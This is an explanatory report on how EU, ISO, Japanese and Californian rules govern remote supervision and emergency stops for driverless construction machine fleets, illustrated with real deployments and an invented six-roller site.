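# Human oversight and emergency stops for autonomous robot fleets on construction sites

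## Machine fleets without drivers and the rules that cover them

Autonomous mobile machinery is mobile machinery with a mode in which it ensures its essential safety functions without permanent interaction by an operator. On construction sites, the term covers excavators, bulldozers, rollers and dump trucks that dig, spread, compact and haul with nobody in the cab or steering remotely. A supervisor is still responsible for the machines, but monitors them rather than driving them. Legislators and standards committees wrote most machinery safety rules for machines with a driver who could see the ground ahead and brake. When a site runs several machines without drivers, spotting hazards and stopping in time depend instead on sensors, software, radio links and a supervisor who may be hundreds of kilometres away.

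Driverless excavators already do paid work. *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) reported in August 2026 that excavator cabs were empty on a number of American sites. Bedrock Robotics is a San Francisco company founded in 2024 by former engineers from Waymo, the self-driving car firm. *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) lists the company's first three operator-free projects but not the number of machines. The projects are a water treatment plant in Nevada, a Texas earthwork site of several million cubic yards, and a job for Zachry Construction of 1.2 million cubic yards (about 0.9 million cubic metres). By late October the company had signed up contractors in Minnesota, Florida, Virginia and several other states, according to *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers*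 (Dina, 2026).

Bedrock describes a safety arrangement on these sites that relies mainly on the machine. A site manager sets the initial plan, and the excavator carries it out and calls for human help if it gets stuck. Building Design+Construction's *Fully automated excavators deployed on construction jobsites* reports that the excavator stops when a person or an unauthorised object comes too close and waits until the area is clear. Bedrock maintains, according to the article, that the site needs no barriers. Kevin Peterson, Bedrock's chief technology officer, told Oitzman that water trucks drive up to the machines and the machines have to react. This approach demands a lot of the sensor system and is very different from keeping people out.

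At the Naruse Dam in Akita Prefecture, northern Japan, one system ran many more machines. The contractor Kajima and its partners built most of the dam's body from cemented sand and gravel, which bulldozers spread in layers and rollers compact. Two Kajima engineers, 出石 and 浜本, report in *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®によるDXソリューション* (2024) that from the 2023 financial year three controllers, whom Kajima calls "IT pilots", ran 14 automated bulldozers, rollers and dump trucks there in shifts, day and night. The controllers worked from Odawara, south-west of Tokyo, and no more of them were needed there than at the dam itself. Kajima's *CSGダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (2025), an application for an industry award, states that one controller could handle up to seven of the dump trucks and describes a function that prevents collisions between trucks.

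The fill work at Naruse has ended. The site held a ceremony for the last load on 20 November 2024 (Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture, 2024), and the concrete was 99.9% complete by June 2026 (Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture, 2026). Automation removed the drivers from 14 machines, giving a ratio of three people to 14 machines, but the site still had a workforce of 376 at the end of December 2024 and 175 in June 2026, according to the same newsletters.

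Japan also has a growing number of public works projects that use automated or remote-controlled machines. MLIT's *「i-Construction 2.0」の２年目（2025年度）の取組成果をまとめました* (2026), a progress report from the infrastructure ministry, counts nine ministry projects with automated construction in the 2025 financial year, up from four, and 41 with remote-controlled machines, up from 21. The automated projects now include river, road and coastal works as well as dams. Projects elsewhere are mostly pilots or plans. Kajima and the Singapore state developer JTC are testing driverless heavy equipment in Jurong West, according to AsiaOne's *Look, no operator* (2026). Komatsu is developing driverless systems for three dump truck models for use in quarries and on construction sites, with a target date of 2027, according to The Construction Index's *Komatsu to develop driverless dump truck systems* (2026).

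### One machine, a fleet and a swarm

Bedrock's excavators and Kajima's dam machines differ in how they are coordinated as well as in number. A single autonomous machine has its own task and treats everything else on the site, including other machines, as an obstacle or as traffic. In a fleet, a common system assigns or coordinates the work of several machines on one site. A swarm is a fleet whose members coordinate mainly through local rules and messages to each other, without a central controller.

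On this scale, Bedrock's current sites count as single machines, even where more than one excavator is working. Peterson described "clusters of machines that work together", perhaps an excavator, a bulldozer, a truck and a grader, as coming soon on the company's roadmap. Bedrock's announcements describe fleets that "self-orchestrate", which could mean either a central scheduler or a swarm. A buyer would want to know which, because the two require different safety evidence.

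出石 and 浜本 describe how the centrally coordinated fleet at Naruse worked. Engineers entered the work area, the number of machines and the thickness of each layer. A scheduler adapted from factory production software then searched for the best order of tasks with a genetic algorithm, a method that repeatedly recombines the better plans it has found. The scheduler took about ten minutes to produce a 12-hour plan with some 30 machines and 1,500 tasks. A control system released the tasks in order and monitored every machine for delays and faults, while another program turned each task into a path and sent it to the machine. Each machine could correct on its own for uneven ground or a load tipped slightly off target.

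A fleet can also include vehicles with human drivers. On an earthwork job north of Sendai, one employee of the earthmoving contractor oversaw an automated bulldozer, an automated roller and four human-driven dump trucks from the Odawara control room over public network lines. At the Shin-Maruyama Dam, a consortium led by Obayashi ran a trial in which several machines worked together to an automatically generated plan. The machines worked without stoppages or delays, according to MLIT's *令和２年度 新丸山ダム本体建設第１期工事*. The consortium aims to use one monitoring room there to coordinate the whole chain from aggregate production to concrete placement.

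Swarm construction is still at the research stage. The best-known demonstration is in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014). The user specifies a finished structure, and software converts it in advance into traffic rules for moving over the building site. Small climbing robots then carry blocks up the structure one at a time. Each robot senses only its immediate surroundings and decides from the blocks already in place whether it may add another. No robot has a schedule or knows what the others are doing, but the rules guarantee that the group builds the specified structure. The demonstration used three robots and lightweight blocks, so it did not test the method with heavy machinery on soft ground.

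The absence of a central controller has both advantages and disadvantages for safety. A central scheduler gives an assessor a plan to inspect and the supervisor one place from which to halt the work, but a fault there can reach every machine. A swarm has no such single point. Its group behaviour is emergent, meaning that it results from interaction between the machines and is not written into any one of them, so checking every robot individually is not enough to assess the swarm.

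### How the rules stack up

The main law in the European Union is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It sets health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machinery placed on the EU market from 20 January 2027. Machinery placed on the market before that date falls under the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC. Among other additions, the Regulation introduces the supervisory function, a remote link through which a supervisor receives information and alerts and can give a few limited orders.

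The Regulation governs the product, while member states largely set the rules on its use. They may impose requirements to protect workers as long as these do not force changes to the machine that conflict with the Regulation. A driverless roller may therefore be lawful to sell across the Union but face different conditions of use in two neighbouring countries. The Regulation does not apply in Nevada, Texas or Akita. American law puts the main responsibility on employers, who must keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. Japan has its own safety rules for automated sites, which relate to keeping people away from moving machines.

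Two definitions in the Regulation matter for fleets. The first, of machinery, includes groups of machines that serve a shared purpose and whose layout and controls make them work as "an integral whole". The law treats a fleet that fits this description as a machine in its own right, so somebody has to assess the whole as well as the parts. The European Commission's guide to the older Directive, which uses the same wording, lists three criteria: a common function, a functional link by which each unit directly affects the others, and a common control system. The Naruse arrangement seems to meet all three. A swarm is harder to classify. Its members constantly affect each other, which is the reason for assessing them together, but "common control system" doesn't clearly describe local rules that run separately on each robot.

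The other definition, "substantial modification", covers retrofits. It means a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or added measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Converting an ordinary excavator to run without a driver and adding a sensor-triggered stop seems likely to qualify. Bedrock advertises a same-day retrofit of existing machines, but Peterson said in August that the company was so far deploying only new equipment fitted out and tested at its headquarters.

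Standards are voluntary, but they have indirect legal force in the EU. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has formally listed, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. General standards apply to all machinery. ISO 12100 covers risk assessment, and ISO 13849-1 covers the reliability of safety-related controls. Other standards each cover one kind of machine and, for that machine, take precedence over the general standards where they differ. Four of these machine-specific standards often come up in discussions of driverless machinery.

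| Standard and edition | Machines covered | Bearing on a construction site |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 17757:2019 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving and mining machines | Closest fit for rollers, excavators, bulldozers and dump trucks |
| ISO 18497:2024, in four parts | Partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous agricultural machinery and tractors | A comparison only: similar open ground, different machines |
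| ISO 3691-4:2023 | Driverless industrial trucks and their systems | Transport in factories and warehouses, such as a prefabrication plant |
| ISO 10218:2025, in two parts | Industrial robots, and the applications and cells that contain them | Robot arms in prefabrication; a partial guide for arms on mobile bases |

Three of the four have changed recently. The 2024 edition of ISO 18497 replaced a single document from 2018, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 replaced texts from 2011, and ISO 3691-4 has been revised since its 2020 edition. A contract or certificate that cites one of these standards without a year is therefore ambiguous. None of the four is about construction robots in general or about swarms. Driverless rollers have a standard for their type of machine, but the manufacturer of a mobile robot that drills ceilings or lays bricks has to draw on parts of several standards and argue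 that they apply.

The rules of the individual site rank lowest, but they can matter more than that suggests. They set who may enter, where the machines may go, and who restarts them after a stop. 出石 and 浜本 wrote in 2024 that no law or manual existed for automated construction, that machine makers could not prescribe how to use it, and that Kajima had therefore drawn up its own rules and manuals for each site. They asked for laws and guidelines that would settle who is responsible after an accident. Contractors with a working system do not usually ask for more regulation, and the request suggests that in-house rules were not enough to get other firms to use the method.

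### Flying builders and laboratory prototypes

Some proposals for construction swarms involve drones that place blocks or print material from the air. The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes means of transport by air, but not machinery mounted on them. It also excludes aeronautical products that fall under the EU's aviation safety regulation, 2018/1139, but only insofar as that regulation covers the relevant safety requirements. On a plain reading, aviation law applies to the aircraft and its flight, while the Machinery Regulation applies to the gripper or print head and any hazard from it that aviation law does not cover, such as a gripper that can crush a hand during loading. It is less clear whether a drone that carries only its own building material counts as a "means of transport" at all, and a manufacturer would do well to settle this with the authorities early.

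The Regulation has a narrow exclusion for research machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". The termite-inspired robots would probably qualify, but not if a university team took them to a building site. A permanent test rig would not qualify either. The Regulation also allows exhibitors to show a non-compliant machine at a trade fair if they display a visible sign that it does not comply and adequately protect people during demonstrations. Engineers can still learn a great deal from excluded prototypes, but nobody has had to show that those prototypes meet the requirements for a commercial fleet.

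### Six rollers: risk assessment and performance levels

The following chapters use one invented example. Six driverless rollers, each weighing 12 tonnes, compact a fill area at 2 metres per second, or 7.2 kilometres per hour. A common system assigns their lanes, which makes them a centrally coordinated fleet, and one person supervises them. Occasionally a surveyor checking the fill's density, or someone else, has to walk onto it. Each roller carries about 24 kilojoules of kinetic energy, roughly as much as a 1.5-tonne car at 20 kilometres per hour. The greater danger is that a roller may drive over someone after knocking them down. Two rollers heading for each other close the gap at 4 metres per second.

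Risk assessment under ISO 12100 starts by setting the machine's limits: what it is for, where it works, and who may come near it. The assessor then lists the hazards, estimates how severe and how likely the harm could be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, design changes come first, then protective devices, then warnings and training. On the invented site, a design change might be a lower speed or a way of measuring density that keeps the surveyor off the fill. A protective device might be a scanner that triggers a protective stop, which the machine's own safety system starts when it detects a person. A sign at the edge of the fill is the weakest remedy because it works only on people who read and obey it.

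The scanner and the brake together perform a safety function, meaning one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a (the lowest) to e (the highest), and each level corresponds to a range of probabilities of dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to work when needed. Level d means a probability of between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one dangerous failure in one to ten million hours of operation. The required level depends on how badly a person could be hurt, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. The invented example assumes level d for the protective stop, but a real manufacturer would have to derive the level from these factors.

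The grade applies to one function on one machine, so the rate of dangerous failures across a fleet rises with the number of machines. If each roller works 2,000 hours a year, a single roller's protective stop at the weak end of level d would fail dangerously once in 500 years on average. Six rollers work 12,000 hours a year, so a dangerous failure would occur among them once in 83 years on average. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If all six rollers depend on one shared transmitter for a stop command, a single fault can disable the command on every roller at once, and multiplying the individual rates does not account for that risk.

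Performance levels grade only how dependably a function works as designed, so a scanner whose electronics meet level d may still fail to detect a kneeling surveyor in dust. If the function that recognises people relies on machine learning, recent changes to the EU's AI Act also affect who has to assess it.

A good accident record cannot replace the calculation. 出石 and 浜本 reported no accidents at Naruse from 2020 to mid-2024. Even if all 14 machines had run without pause for those four years, they would have logged only about 490,000 hours. By a standard statistical rule, an accident-free record of that length is enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about six events per million hours, which is six times the upper limit of level d. The actual hours were far fewer because the site cuts back its work in the snow season, and an accident record doesn't include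 dangerous failures that happen while nobody is nearby. Manufacturers therefore have to use component data and the structure of the control system to establish failure rates as low as level d requires before the machines start work.

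## What a remote supervisor must be able to see and do

The Machinery Directive, which applies until January 2027, has no requirements for the person who supervises driverless machines. Its rules are written for a driver who rides on the machine, walks beside it or steers it by remote control. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) lists the failure to cover machines without a driver among the Directive's gaps. Belingard and Boy (2023), in *Machinery*, compare the old and new laws line by line, and the Directive's column is blank beside the definition of a supervisor and the whole section on the supervisory function.

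The new rules are in Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which lists the essential health and safety requirements. The relevant parts are the definitions in section 3.1.1, the supervisory function in section 3.2.4, and a paragraph on control systems in section 3.3.

### Supervisors and drivers

Section 3.1.1 defines a driver as an operator responsible for a machine's movement, including someone who guides it by remote control. A supervisor is responsible only for supervising autonomous machines. Someone who steers an excavator with a joystick, even from another city, is therefore its driver, and the rules for remote-controlled machinery apply. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if an expected validation signal does not arrive in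 time.

Some machines would move between the two sets of rules during a shift. Bedrock's excavators, for example, call for human help when they get stuck. A helper who only looks at the situation and restarts the machine is supervising it, but one who takes over the arm and tracks becomes a driver under the EU definitions. The manufacturer has to provide for both roles.

Engineers often describe these roles by where the human stands in relation to the control loop. A person is "in the loop" when the machine needs human input for each action, as in remote driving. A person is "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while someone monitors it and can step in. With the human "out of the loop", nobody monitors the machine, or nobody could step in soon enough to matter. The supervisory function puts a person on the loop. (The EU's AI Act has a separate article on human oversight.)

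The Regulation, however, deliberately assigns the most urgent safety functions to the machine rather than the supervisor. Section 3.3 requires an autonomous machine's control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor has ordered the action. If the supervisor of the six invented rollers orders one to start while a surveyor is standing in front of it, the roller must not move. The requirement exists largely because a supervisor may react too slowly. If the supervisor takes three seconds to notice the surveyor and press a button, a roller moving at 2 metres per second travels 6 metres before its brakes begin to act.

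### What the supervisory function allows

Section 3.2.4 limits the supervisor's orders to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and a safe state. A machine is in a safe state when it and its load create no unacceptable risk and it can stay in that condition. A roller that stops on soft fill near an embankment edge may not be in a safe position, because the edge could give way under it.

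The list does not include steering round a puddle, raising the speed or assigning a new lane. Somebody has to assign lanes on any working site, but Section 3.2.4 does not cover work planning, so a manufacturer would do well to keep planning commands separate from the supervisory function, even if both appear on the same screen.

All of these orders require that the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and that the protective devices are operational. An indirect view presumably includes cameras. A live map is more doubtful, because it shows the rollers' reported positions and may leave out a surveyor who carries no tracking tag.

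The information must also give the supervisor "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. It must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. If the system could have predicted that a roller would leave its lane, an alarm that sounds only afterwards may therefore not comply. The machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is not active.

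### An official guide without the relevant chapter

Manufacturers have no official interpretation of these rules yet. The Commission is publishing its guide to the Regulation in instalments. In April, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2026), which drafts the guide, planned to cover autonomous mobile machinery after overhead power lines. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running update from a company that sells compliance software, lists four published chapters as of 11 November 2026, on the protection of control systems against corruption, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The notes on autonomous mobile machinery were still being finalised. The Commission expects to publish the full guide in the last quarter of 2026 but has given no exact date.

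The guide will not be binding when it appears. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the Commission confirmed that it is purely supportive. In a discussion of seat belts at the same meeting, member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text, regardless of the guide's interpretation. The wording of section 3.2.4 therefore matters, and it is unclear in at least three places.

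Section 3.2.4 requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function "where relevant" but does not explain when that is. The phrase could mean that the rules apply only if somebody supervises the machine from a distance. That would be odd, because a manufacturer who offers no remote link would avoid the section altogether, including its rule that the machine cannot run without an active supervisory function, while a competitor who adds a link for extra safety would take on all of these duties.

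The phrase could also refer to the risk assessment. A supervisory function would then be relevant whenever a remote person could reduce a risk that the machine cannot deal with alone, such as a fire in the engine bay or a roller sliding towards an edge. This interpretation fits the rest of Annex III better. Under Section 3.3.3, for example, the risk assessment determines whether an autonomous machine needs a protected zone, sensors that detect people, or both. The six rollers need a supervisory function on either interpretation. A small machine inside a locked enclosure might not, but its manufacturer should be ready to explain why.

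The supervisory function is defined as remote, "non permanent" surveillance, so the supervisor may look away. Yet the function has to be active whenever the machine operates. The two rules are compatible if "active" describes the equipment, meaning that the link is up, information is flowing and alerts can get through, whether or not anyone is looking. Elsewhere, Annex III directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which also counts against requiring the supervisor to watch a screen all day.

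Section 3.2.4 requires the information to alert the supervisor, which an alarm in an empty control room cannot do. The most sensible interpretation is that someone must be within reach of the alerts and able to respond, but the Regulation sets no response time and does not require the system to check that anyone is there. A manufacturer could add such a check. On the invented site, the rollers could be set not to start until a supervisor has logged in, and to stop if an urgent alert goes unanswered for, say, 20 seconds. Making sure the employer keeps someone at the desk is largely a matter for national rules on the use of machinery.

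The two conditions on the supervisor's orders apply to stopping a machine as well as to starting and moving it. Taken literally, they require the supervisor's stop button for the fourth roller to be disabled when dust blocks the camera view of that roller, which is exactly when a sensible person would want to press the button. Section 1.2.4.3, however, requires the emergency stop to be available and operational at all times, regardless of the operating mode.

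Section 3.3.3 narrows the contradiction by stating that section 1.2.4, which includes the emergency stop, does not apply to the travelling function of mobile machinery. On a plain reading, the always-available emergency stop covers a roller's vibrating drum or an excavator's swinging arm, but not driving, which could crush a surveyor. General braking requirements still apply to driving, but section 3.3.3 does not require that a remote supervisor without a view be able to stop an autonomous machine's travel.

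Manufacturers can avoid this problem in two ways, which work well together. They can make the machine treat a lost view as a fault and stop by itself, so that nobody has to order a stop blind. The Regulation already requires something similar for protective devices, which must remain fully effective or give a stop command. However, this method loses working time whenever the picture drops out. Manufacturers can also build the emergency stop as a separate device outside the supervisory function, so that it works whether or not the supervisor has a view. The drafters probably had starting and moving in mind when they added the conditions, since moving an unseen machine is usually far more dangerous than stopping it. It would help if the guide confirmed that intention.

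If the fourth roller's scanner fails, the roller has to stop, and the supervisor may not order it to a safe position while a protective device is out of action. Somebody has to walk out to it across the fill, and the supervisor needs to stop the other five rollers first.

### The screen for six rollers

The table applies these requirements to the invented site. The right-hand column shows one possible design, because the Regulation prescribes results and leaves the layout to the manufacturer.

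| Requirement in Annex III | On the invented supervisor's screen |
|---|---|
| View of movement and working area | Live camera coverage of the whole fill, and a map with all six rollers, their lanes, headings and speeds |
| View of the machine's operation | Whether each roller is working, stopped or faulty, and the reason for any stop |
| View of safe positioning | Distance to embankment edges and other rollers, with the agreed parking places marked |
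| Protective devices operational | State of the person-detecting scanner and the brakes on each roller |
| Alerts to present or impending danger | A person on the fill, a roller drifting out of its lane, two rollers on converging paths, a scanner losing range in dust |
| Limited orders | Stop, start and move to parking place, each marked with the roller's number |

The supervisor's view has to cover the travel and working area. Separate camera pictures from six rollers would probably not be enough, because a surveyor may be in danger from a roller that is not in the same picture. A camera on a mast could show the spaces between the machines. The screen should also display the age of each picture. If the images arrive 1.5 seconds late, every roller is up to 3 metres from where it appears to be, and two rollers heading for each other are up to 6 metres closer together than they look. A frozen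 picture is worse than a blank screen because the supervisor may mistake it for a live view.

Starting a machine needs the most care. Under section 1.2.2, an operator must be able to make sure from the control position that nobody is in the danger zones. Otherwise, the control system must prevent starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning signal, and people must have time to get away or prevent the start. A mast camera cannot see a surveyor crouching behind a 12-tonne roller, so the supervisor's check would not be reliable. The scanners should therefore cover the area behind the machine and block the start if someone is there. Section 3.3 also requires each remote control unit to identify clearly the machine it controls. A supervisor with six identical rollers on one screen could easily restart the wrong one.

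### Cranes and the hold-to-run rule

Lifting machinery comes under a stricter rule. Section 4.2.1 requires hold-to-run controls for its movements, so a crane moves only while the operator keeps the control pressed. This keeps the operator in the control loop throughout every movement.

The section has one exception. Where a collision is impossible during all or part of a movement, the manufacturer may use controls that nobody has to hold, which let the machine run to a pre-selected position and stop there automatically. A low risk of collision may not be enough, because the exception refers to the absence of risk.

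The exception will rarely cover a whole lift by an unattended crane on an ordinary building site, because loads swing in the wind, workers gather where materials land, and the building gets taller every week. But the exception also covers partial movements, so a manufacturer could divide the lift. A person would use a hold-to-run control to raise the load clear of the ground, the crane would carry it automatically along a path above every obstacle, and a person would take over again to set it down. A second crane whose jib can reach the same airspace brings back the collision risk, unless a system reliably keeps the two apart. To automate the whole lift, the contractor would need conditions closer to a factory's, with a closed-off lifting area, fixed pick-up and set-down points, and loads that cannot swing into anything.

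A person could also hold the control at a remote desk, but this would be remote operation, not supervision, and one operator could hardly run several cranes this way at once. Section 4.1.2.7 also requires the operating position to give the widest possible view of the paths of moving parts, which a remote desk would have to match with cameras. Whatever the control method, the load must not creep dangerously or fall unexpectedly if the power fails or the operator stops operating the crane.

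The Regulation defines a lifting operation as moving unit loads of goods or persons when this requires a change of level. An excavator seems to meet this definition when it lowers a concrete pipe into a trench, but not when it digs loose soil. A contractor who buys a driverless excavator for both jobs should ask whether its approval covers lowering pipes. A fixed tower crane is probably not mobile machinery, so the supervisory function in section 3.2.4 would not apply to it. A crawler crane that travels around the site would come under the rules for both lifting machinery and mobile machinery.

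### Supervision in the ISO standards

ISO 17757, the standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, gives the supervising person a broader role than the EU's supervisory function does. In its first edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), the supervisor system is the main user interface and the "command and control centre" for autonomous operation. The operator using it controls the machines and is responsible for them. The operator may also give a machine a destination or navigation input while it remains in autonomous mode, an order that the EU function does not include.

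The 2017 edition also has different rules for stopping. A remote supervisor system must have an all-stop that halts every autonomous machine under the operator's control, and the clause does not make this depend on the operator having a view of the machines. It recommends that the supplier state the expected and maximum delay before the brakes engage, which a buyer needs to calculate stopping distances. After an all-stop, an operator has to intervene before any machine moves again. Under the EU Regulation, a machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention if this creates no hazardous situation. A manufacturer might want that freedom for machines like Bedrock's excavators, which often have to stop for people and vehicles.

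ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019) replaced the first edition and remains current after a 2024 review. The contents list published by DIN, the German standards institute, still includes the clauses on all-stop and remote stop systems. Manufacturers who follow the standard still have to check section 3.2.4 of the EU text separately, because a machine with an excellent all-stop can still accept commands that the EU text does not allow.

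European officials are now comparing existing standards with the new legal requirements. The review includes autonomous behaviour, according to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report from CECE, the European association for the construction equipment industry. The Commission will list standards with gaps under restrictions instead of rejecting them. If a restriction excludes a requirement, a manufacturer that follows the standard would not be presumed to comply with that requirement.

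ISO 18497, the agricultural standard, is a looser comparison. California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, described the superseded 2018 edition as performance-based, meaning it sets the required safety results and largely lets the designer decide how to achieve them.

### American rules

US employers' general federal duty to keep the workplace safe does not specify what a remote supervisor must see, which orders the supervisor may give, or what happens when the link fails. Employers have to work this out for each site. Cal/OSHA likewise found no federal requirement for an operator to be stationed on agricultural equipment.

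Section 3441(b) of California's safety orders, published in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment*, requires all self-propelled equipment to have an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls" when moving under its own power. The operator may use another position on the vehicle if suitable controls are close at hand. The operator may be off the machine only if it is guided by furrows and travels no faster than 2 miles per hour. That operator must have a good view of the machine's path and of nearby workers, and must be within 10 feet (about 3 metres) of controls that are easy to reach without climbing over anything. The rollers in this report's invented example travel at about 4.5 miles per hour, and their supervisor may be in another town.

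The rule belongs to the state's orders for agricultural operations, so it does not govern rollers on a building site. It is still a useful test case for how a regulator moves from an operator on the machine to one at a distance. Cal/OSHA dates the first version to about 1960 and the present opening sentence to 1977. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* explains that the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop drivers jumping off moving tractors, which had killed and injured field workers. A machine with nobody on board removes the danger to the rider, but people working nearby still need protection.

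Manufacturers have twice asked for a change. The state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board rejected a 2019 petition after Cal/OSHA found a "dearth of empirical study" on the safety of autonomous equipment. In December 2021, Monarch Tractor asked for an exception for driver-optional tractors. According to the board, Monarch based its proposed conditions on a temporary experimental variance that Cal/OSHA had granted it. Precision Farming Dealer (2022) reported that the board rejected the request four to three in June 2022. The board called new rules premature and told its staff to follow Monarch's trial. Monarch filed notices in November 2025 laying off 97 workers.

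The Mendocino Voice (2026) found no formal proposal for a new rule by the end of August 2026. An advisory committee of manufacturers, growers, unions, officials and engineers had met three times, most recently in August 2025. Agency staff had drafted options but not published them. Six driverless robots were treating vines at night near Hopland while a person in the field controlled them. Each weighs about 900 pounds (roughly 400 kilograms), around a thirtieth of the weight of a hypothetical construction roller. The county's agricultural commissioner, Angela Godwin, understands that the state bars fully driverless work only when employees are in the area, because an empty field is not a place of employment. Cal/OSHA has not confirmed this.

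Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, told the newspaper that unions wanted safety data from Californian farms but that existing law prevented anyone from collecting it. This is a real obstacle, but California can authorise a limited trial instead of choosing between a ban and general permission, as it did with Monarch's variance. A trial that depends on one company can end if that company runs out of money, so the state would need several operators to report stops, near misses and hours worked in the same way.

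## What an emergency stop must do for one machine and for a group

The supervisor of a driverless fleet can order a machine to stop from a screen, but a surveyor on the fill, who has no screen, may notice the danger first. Both may need an emergency stop, which a person starts deliberately to avert actual or impending danger. The main European rules on emergency stops are in section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The Machinery Directive has almost the same wording on stopping, so little changes when the Regulation replaces it.

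### From pressing the button to restarting the machine

An emergency stop begins when somebody presses a button, usually red on a yellow background. The button latches, meaning it stays pressed and keeps the stop command active after the person lets go. The machine has to stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". It stays stopped until somebody deliberately releases the button. Releasing the button must only permit a restart, which takes a separate action on the start control.

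The separate restart protects people whom the person releasing the button cannot see. Suppose the surveyor on the invented site presses a stop button at the edge of the fill and walks out to take a reading. A colleague finds the button pressed, assumes someone knocked it by accident and releases it. If releasing the button restarted the six rollers, they would start moving with the surveyor among them. With a separate restart, the rollers stay still until the supervisor has checked the fill and started them.

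Stop commands also take priority over start commands. The European Commission explains in its guide to the Directive that this prevents one operator's start command from overriding another's stop. Section 1.2.2 allows only one control position to operate a machine at a time, but it exempts stop controls. A fleet can therefore have many stop controls even if its machines can be started from only one place.

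Deciding where the buttons should go is harder. The Commission's guide bases their number and location on the size of the machinery, the number of operators and the position of the danger zones. For a long machine such as a conveyor, it suggests a rope that people can pull anywhere along its length. A button on the side of a moving 12-tonne roller would be a poor choice because someone would have to walk up to the roller to press it. The 2017 edition of ISO 17757 requires a means of stopping every autonomous machine from a safe distance.

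People on foot on open ground will usually need a portable emergency stop, which must have a dependable radio link. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, has separate clauses on portable control stations and on resetting wireless ones (ISO, 2015).

### What happens to the power

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the power, using three categories from IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the actuators (the parts that move the machine, such as motors and hydraulic cylinders). A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, then cuts it once the machine is still. In a category 2 stop, the machine also brakes under control, but the power stays on afterwards.

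ISO 13850 allows categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, but not category 2. The European Commission describes the same two methods in its guide and explains that the power has to go off because a fault in the control system could otherwise set a stationary machine moving. An operational stop may leave the power on, which makes it easier to resume work quickly. In that case, Section 1.2.4.2 requires the machine to monitor and maintain the stop. The Commission treats this monitoring as a safety-related part of the control system, so it needs an adequate performance level.

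For the invented roller, a category 0 stop is simpler and has fewer parts that can fail. Category 1 is better if the roller's hydraulic drive does much of the braking, since cutting the power first would remove that braking. Neither category guarantees good brakes. ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015) does not cover braking, even though braking can be part of an emergency stop. ISO 17757 refers to separate standards for the brakes of wheeled and crawler machines.

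### A backup that depends on somebody noticing

A protective stop, unlike an emergency stop, does not have to latch. The machine may restart by itself, but only if, as the Commission's guide explains, the means of protecting people are in place and working correctly. A roller that stops for the surveyor could carry on once the surveyor has walked away. It should not restart by itself after an emergency stop, because the person who pressed the button may have seen something that no sensor can detect.

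The Regulation describes emergency stops as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". According to the Commission, an emergency stop gives people a chance to intervene when a dangerous situation arises despite the other measures, but does not itself provide protection. Somebody has to notice the danger, decide to act and reach the button, which takes time.

If the hypothetical roller is moving at 2 metres per second, and its brakes begin to act half a second after a stop command and slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second, a protective stop takes about 2.3 metres. A supervisor's three-second reaction time adds 6 metres, for a total of 8.3 metres. Better brakes would hardly reduce this total, because braking accounts for only 1.3 metres of it.

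The driver is the person best placed to stop a machine in an emergency. A driverless site has no such person, and the supervisor may be watching a different roller. The manufacturer can't make up for this by adding more stop buttons. In effect, the backup rule requires the other safeguards to keep the site acceptably safe even if nobody presses a button in time.

An emergency stop is still worth having because people notice dangers that a person-detecting scanner is not designed to find, such as a crack opening along the embankment, smoke coming from an engine bay, or a buried cable exposed by the drum. Somebody standing on the fill is likely to see these before a supervisor in another town does, which is a good reason to give everyone who goes there a portable stop device.

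### The exception for driving

Under section 3.3.3, section 1.2.4 "does not apply to the travelling function". This exempts driving from the rules on the normal stop, the operational stop and the stopping of related machines, as well as those on the emergency stop.

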